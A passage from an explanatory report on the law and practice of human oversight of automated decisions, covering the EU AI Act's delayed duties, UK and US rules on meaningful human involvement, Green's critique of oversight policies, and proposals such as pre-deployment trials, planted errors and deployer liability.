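None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. Its stated reason is delay in preparing technical standards and the national bodies that will apply the rules. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

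The same regulation weakened the Act's AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers of AI systems used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Before this change, Corrêa and colleagues had mentioned AI literacy as one of the Act's answers to the objection that overseers know too little to challenge a machine. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

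Companies preparing for 2027 have little official guidance on what effective oversight means. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has left guidelines on meeting the requirements, and on the duties of providers and deployers, for later. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

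Technical standards matter more than guidelines because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards body had published only one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a significant decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU left this idea to guidelines and courts, while the UK has put it in the statute. The article does not define "meaningful", but when organisations assess whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far they reached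 the decision through profiling.

Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate most other decisions if they offer the safeguards in Article 22C. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser without a new act of parliament.

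The Information Commissioner's Office has more detailed guidance on AI, most of which it wrote before these changes. The guidance says reviewers' involvement should be active rather than token. They should consider all the available data and other relevant factors, weigh up the system's recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

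A high agreement rate is a sensible reason to ask for evidence of real assessment, and an organisation with no such evidence has a problem.

Under the new articles, people can have fewer rights when a human takes part in the decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the Article 22C safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026, give people the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if there was meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result. If the baker's bank had refused her automatically, she could have insisted on explaining the ovens to a person. If an officer had considered the score and her accounts before refusing her, she would have no such right under Article 22C, although the rest of data protection law would still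 protect her.

### The duty to inquire

For public bodies, Huq looks to an older rule that applies whether or not a decision is automated. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, stopped its predecessor's plan to reorganise local schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

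The Tameside duty would require an official to make reasonable inquiries before approving an AI system's recommendation. An immigration official who accepts a recommendation from IPIC, the Home Office's tool, without knowing what facts it used may not have done so. *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's advice to councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they were.

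The argument is attractive because it covers the cases that Article 22C leaves out. The Home Office's position that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool would be no defence to a claim under Tameside, because the duty belongs to the official who decides.

But the duty is modest. Courts normally let public bodies choose how much to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with so little. An official who reads the tool's summary and asks one sensible question might meet the duty. It does not bind private companies, so it does not help the baker. A claimant also has to know that a machine was involved, and the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often do not know.

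The committee also complained that AI developers are far too free to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. Tameside does not address this problem and might worsen it, because it makes the official responsible for inquiries into a system that only the developer fully understands.

### California's definition, and Colorado's lack of one

California has the clearest definition of human involvement among these laws. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, approved in September 2025, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement, which requires a person who does all of the following:

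- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

As under the GDPR, a business can avoid the rules by adding a person, but that person has to do some analysis. Cigna's doctors would fail this definition if they signed denials without opening the patients' files, because they would not have analysed any other relevant information, regardless of whether 1.2 seconds is too short for a review. A loan officer who reads the baker's accounts for a minute and then agrees with the score would be harder to classify, since the definition does not say how thorough an analysis must be.

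Colorado's 2024 AI law gave people who received an adverse decision from a high-risk system the chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. It did not define what the reviewer had to know or do, so someone who glanced at the file and confirmed the decision might have satisfied it. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while it argued over changes. The 2024 wording is therefore better evidence of what lawmakers first wanted than of what companies must do now.

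### The checklist against the law

Authority and competence are the easiest requirements to write into a law, and most of these laws or their official guidance include both. None sets a minimum time per case or deals directly with what happens to a reviewer who disagrees. Hennis advises companies to check that a reviewer has the time and standing to contradict the model in front of a manager "who would rather not hear it", which is good advice but goes beyond the wording of the GDPR.

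In the table, "deployer" means the law leaves the item to the organisation using the system. A court could still treat an impossible workload or a penalty for disagreeing as evidence that a review was not genuine.

| Law | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Required by the guidelines | Deployer | Required by the guidelines | Deployer |
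| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Overseer must be able to interpret the output and understand the system's limits; facts outside the system are up to the deployer | Required, with training | Deployer, unless "necessary support" includes it | Required, including power to override and stop | Deployer, apart from awareness of automation bias |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D, with the regulator's guidance | Reviewer should weigh all available data and other factors | Required by the guidance | Deployer | Required by the guidance | Deployer |
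| UK, Tameside duty (public bodies only) | Official must take reasonable steps to get relevant facts | Only as far as the inquiry needs it | Only if haste makes the inquiry unreasonable | Not part of this duty | Deployer |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Deployer | Required | Deployer |
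| Colorado's AI law, 2024 wording | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Human review on appeal if technically feasible; powers not defined | Deployer |

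## What regulators could require instead of a human signature

An organisation can satisfy most rules on human involvement by appointing a competent reviewer with the power to override the machine. It does not have to show that the reviewer catches any errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that public agencies should have to provide evidence of this before using an algorithm.

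### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that set out what people should do when governments use algorithms. They take three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The GDPR's Article 22 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
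| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful", and the conditions they suggest rarely improve decisions |

Green's main objection is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Several of the documents recommend explaining the algorithm's output, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The loan evaluators, by contrast, overrode an algorithm more accurately after seeing its reasons, so an agency would have to test an explanation before relying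 on it.

Green also thinks the policies do harm by making bad systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on the judges' discretion. It upheld one defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if judges may never let the scores change a sentence, they have no reason to use them.

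In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible. The investigators were partly a moral crumple zone, although they had the power to look further.

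### Evidence and approval before use

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". In the first of two stages, an agency writes a report to justify using an algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests.

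| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show by experiment that staff can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. Green suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. Once the system is running, the agency should track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

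In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

### Reviewers who do add value

Green would assume that human oversight doesn't work until someone proves that it does. Researchers have since proved it for some reviewers. A minority of bail judges improved on the algorithm, as did the car-parts merchants who adjusted sales forecasts and Zalando's managers, who set better discounts. Green also mentions the Allegheny County hotline staff, who caught many faulty scores.

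These cases support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have identified the useful overrides without measuring them. But they count against Green's claim that an agency should fix or abandon any algorithm that leaves out something essential to the decision. A lender can't list every reason why a healthy shop might close for four months. If its model is right about 98% of applicants, abandoning it because it lacks information about the baker's ovens could hurt far more people than keeping it and employing a loan officer to ask applicants about such closures.

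Good reviewers could also fail the experiments Green proposes. A laboratory test with written cases would leave out the calls and family records that probably helped the hotline staff. A live trial would avoid this problem. Peru's environmental agency ran one, comparing managers with an algorithm on real cases.

Going back to having people decide alone is not a safe default either. The bail judges who overrode the algorithm badly would not necessarily decide better without it.

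### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites Green in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) and also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. Most of the paper is about 12 assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong.

Regulators could require a system to hand over to a person in good time when something unusual happens. The Uber test car in Tempe alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg, according to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine.

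People who have the right to override a computer's decision may not feel free to use it. Staff at Poland's job centres rarely changed the computer's profiles, and the European Union paper reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The low override rate is therefore even weaker evidence that the profiles were accurate.

Staff may also have the wrong priorities. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without checking them properly.

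The Supervisor recommends giving reviewers enough time, decent working conditions, training that includes examples of the system failing, and confidence that they won't suffer for overriding it. It also recommends regular outside audits and, for critical decisions, a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, an error gets past both only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it, so the real figure could be much higher.

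The paper does not rank these measures or estimate their costs, and the evidence for some of them is mixed. For example, the paper suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, but this did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Its call for standard metrics of how well oversight works is more useful, because regulators could then find out which of the other measures are worth paying for.

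### Five possible requirements

A regulator could combine any of the requirements in this table.

| Requirement | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment | The organisation may use the system only if a trial shows that its reviewers improve decisions | Staff time and delay | People may behave differently after a year of routine work |
| Planted errors | Reviewers unknowingly receive some outputs that are known to be wrong | Extra cases, and someone to write them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
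| Limited override rights | People may override only where overriding has helped before | Good records of outcomes | Blocks good overrides in new situations |
| Protected time and refusals | The regulator caps caseloads and bans penalties for justified refusals | More staff | Time alone does not supply missing facts |
| Liability on the deployer | The organisation pays for wrongful decisions, whoever signed them | Compensation and insurance | Many victims never find out or never claim |

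### Trials before deployment

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if people could not prevent its biases.

A bank could run such a trial on old applications whose outcomes it knows, comparing officers working alone, the model working alone, and officers using the model. Suppose officers alone are wrong in 5% of cases and officers using the model in 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank would need about 1,500 decisions from each of these two groups. At ten minutes per decision, that takes 250 hours per group. The bank would need more decisions if only a few officers made them all, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike. A large bank could afford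 this, but it would be expensive for a small town council.

Trial conditions also have to match those of the job. If a software provider tests its product on officers who handle 20 files a day, the result is weak evidence of how it will work at a bank that gives them 400.

### Planting known errors

Airports already use planted errors. Threat Image Projection software adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The European Union paper recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions.

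Suppose a bank plants 100 wrong refusals among a loan officer's cases over a year and she catches 70. Her true rate may be higher or lower, because a different 100 would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95% range is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

or roughly 61% to 79%. If the regulator requires a rate of 75%, this result does not prove that she falls short, and if it requires 65%, it does not prove that she passes. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be about 50% to 90%. With 400, it would be about 66% to 74%, but at ten minutes each those cases would take up 67 hours of her year.

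A reviewer who rejects every output would catch all 100, so the test must also include outputs that are known to be right.

Planted errors can reveal things that approval records cannot, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. But the bank must make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a real applicant, even if the officer approves it. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real mistakes, and the bank may not know about the kinds that everyone misses.

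Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, which is one reason airports do it. A bank that plants errors for one month and then stops should not assume that its officers will keep catching as many.

### Limiting overrides

Zalando could identify its managers' bad discounts in advance, but a court would find it much harder to decide which bail judges should keep the right to override.

Limits also risk excluding the cases where an organisation most needs a person. If a bank has no record of overrides for shops that closed for a refit, an officer who hears about the ovens would have no right to act. The officer might also stop asking such questions, since the economic models predict that people investigate less when their findings won't affect the decision. A better rule would let anyone refer a case to a colleague who has the right to override.

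### Time and freedom to refuse

A regulator could limit the number of cases a reviewer handles each day, which is easier to inspect than the quality of her thinking. At ten minutes per case, an officer can review 42 applications in a seven-hour day. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would need about 11 full-time officers to review them all, or one or two if it sent only a tenth of them to a person.

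However, a limit on cases would not have given Cigna's doctors the patients' files. Protection for reviewers who refuse is harder to enforce, because a manager can punish them without writing it down. An inspector could at least ban targets for acceptance, look for bonuses that reward speed, and check whether reviewers who often refuse get worse appraisals. The organisation still needs to be able to correct a reviewer who refuses for no good reason.

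### Making the deployer pay

If the deployer is liable no matter who signed off on a decision, it gains less from having an employee to blame. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be allowed to blame the staff when oversight fails. Employees would keep some responsibility, depending on what could reasonably be expected of them.

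Liability leaves the organisation free to choose between reviewers, a better model and fewer automated decisions. But it works only if wrongful decisions actually cost the organisation money. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, each wrongful refusal does £5,000 of harm, and a review costs £5 and catches 70% of these errors. Leaving aside any mistakes the reviewer adds, each review prevents average harm of

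0.02 × 0.7 × £5,000 = £70

so it is well worth £5. But if only 5% of the people wrongly refused claim compensation, the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, the review saves the bank just £3.50. The bank would do better to skip the reviews and pay the few people who claim. Fines based on an audited error rate would reduce this problem, because they don't depend on the baker discovering that the model misread her accounts.

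Deployers may also have to pay for faults that only the developer could have found. They would then need a right to recover the money from the developer, or enough information to test the system themselves.

### Financial regulators and responsibility for the whole process

Financial regulators have begun to favour making someone responsible for a whole process. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England their existing controls were under strain as generative AI and AI agents moved into core work. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. Another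 version of the article names IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB. The article says regulators warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that they want someone at each firm to be responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have arranged before AI.

Individual review can still have a place. The consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a human in the loop as one of six forms of oversight and says it may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example is approving a health insurance claim, although Cigna's record shows how little review that approval can involve. The other forms include a kill switch for stopping the system and a way for customers to appeal.

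The draft also recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective, reward them for the quality of their reviews, and investigate people who always approve an AI agent's recommendations. Firms and individuals remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring. These practices are not binding. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB presented the resulting framework in October.

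Making an executive responsible for the whole process puts the duty on someone who can change the model, the staffing and the targets. But her approval can become a formality if she doesn't know how often the process goes wrong, so she needs the results of trials and planted errors as much as a regulator does. Firms also need to know what the regulator will accept. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in its recent findings on AI, said little about what it expects.

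### When the records change the work

All these requirements produce records, and people adapt to what an organisation records. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records on algorithmic systems. They found tension between what organisations wanted for themselves and what outsiders required, and they found that some employees resisted the new practices. They argue that an organisation has to change how work is done so that it can be recorded, and that staff then adjust to the recording system or try to evade it.

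A bank that must log every override might give its loan officers a menu of ten reasons. If the model refuses a loan to a bakery that had closed to replace its ovens, and none of the reasons fits, the officer picks the nearest one or lets the refusal stand. The log looks complete either way, but the bank doesn't learn what its model missed. A survey can show that such problems exist, but not how often they make decisions worse. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking for fewer records and reading a sample of whole files.

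Organisations can also game the tests. A bank could choose its best officers for the trial, lighten their workload that month, or plant obvious errors. An outside auditor who writes the planted cases and chooses the dates would make this harder, although officers may still learn to recognise the auditor's style. Auditors cost money, so a regulator may want to reserve them for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

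### Decisions that may need a person anyway

Some people would want a human to decide even if that led to more mistakes. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that justice for an individual requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Catching more mistakes would not answer these objections, because they are not about accuracy.

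Respecting one person can harm another, however. If human decisions wrongly refused 30 more applicants in every 1,000, those 30 would be harmed by a process that the others might prefer. Green, citing earlier work by Huq, accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

A bank can often treat loan applicants with respect without losing accuracy. It could let the model approve straightforward applications and, before refusing the baker, offer her a conversation with someone who can reopen the case. When the decision is whether to take a child from its parents, however, a legislature could reasonably insist that a person decide, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. It should give dignity as the reason and require agencies to measure the loss of accuracy. It should also require the person deciding to meet the family, because a signature from someone who has only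 read a score doesn't respect the family's dignity.
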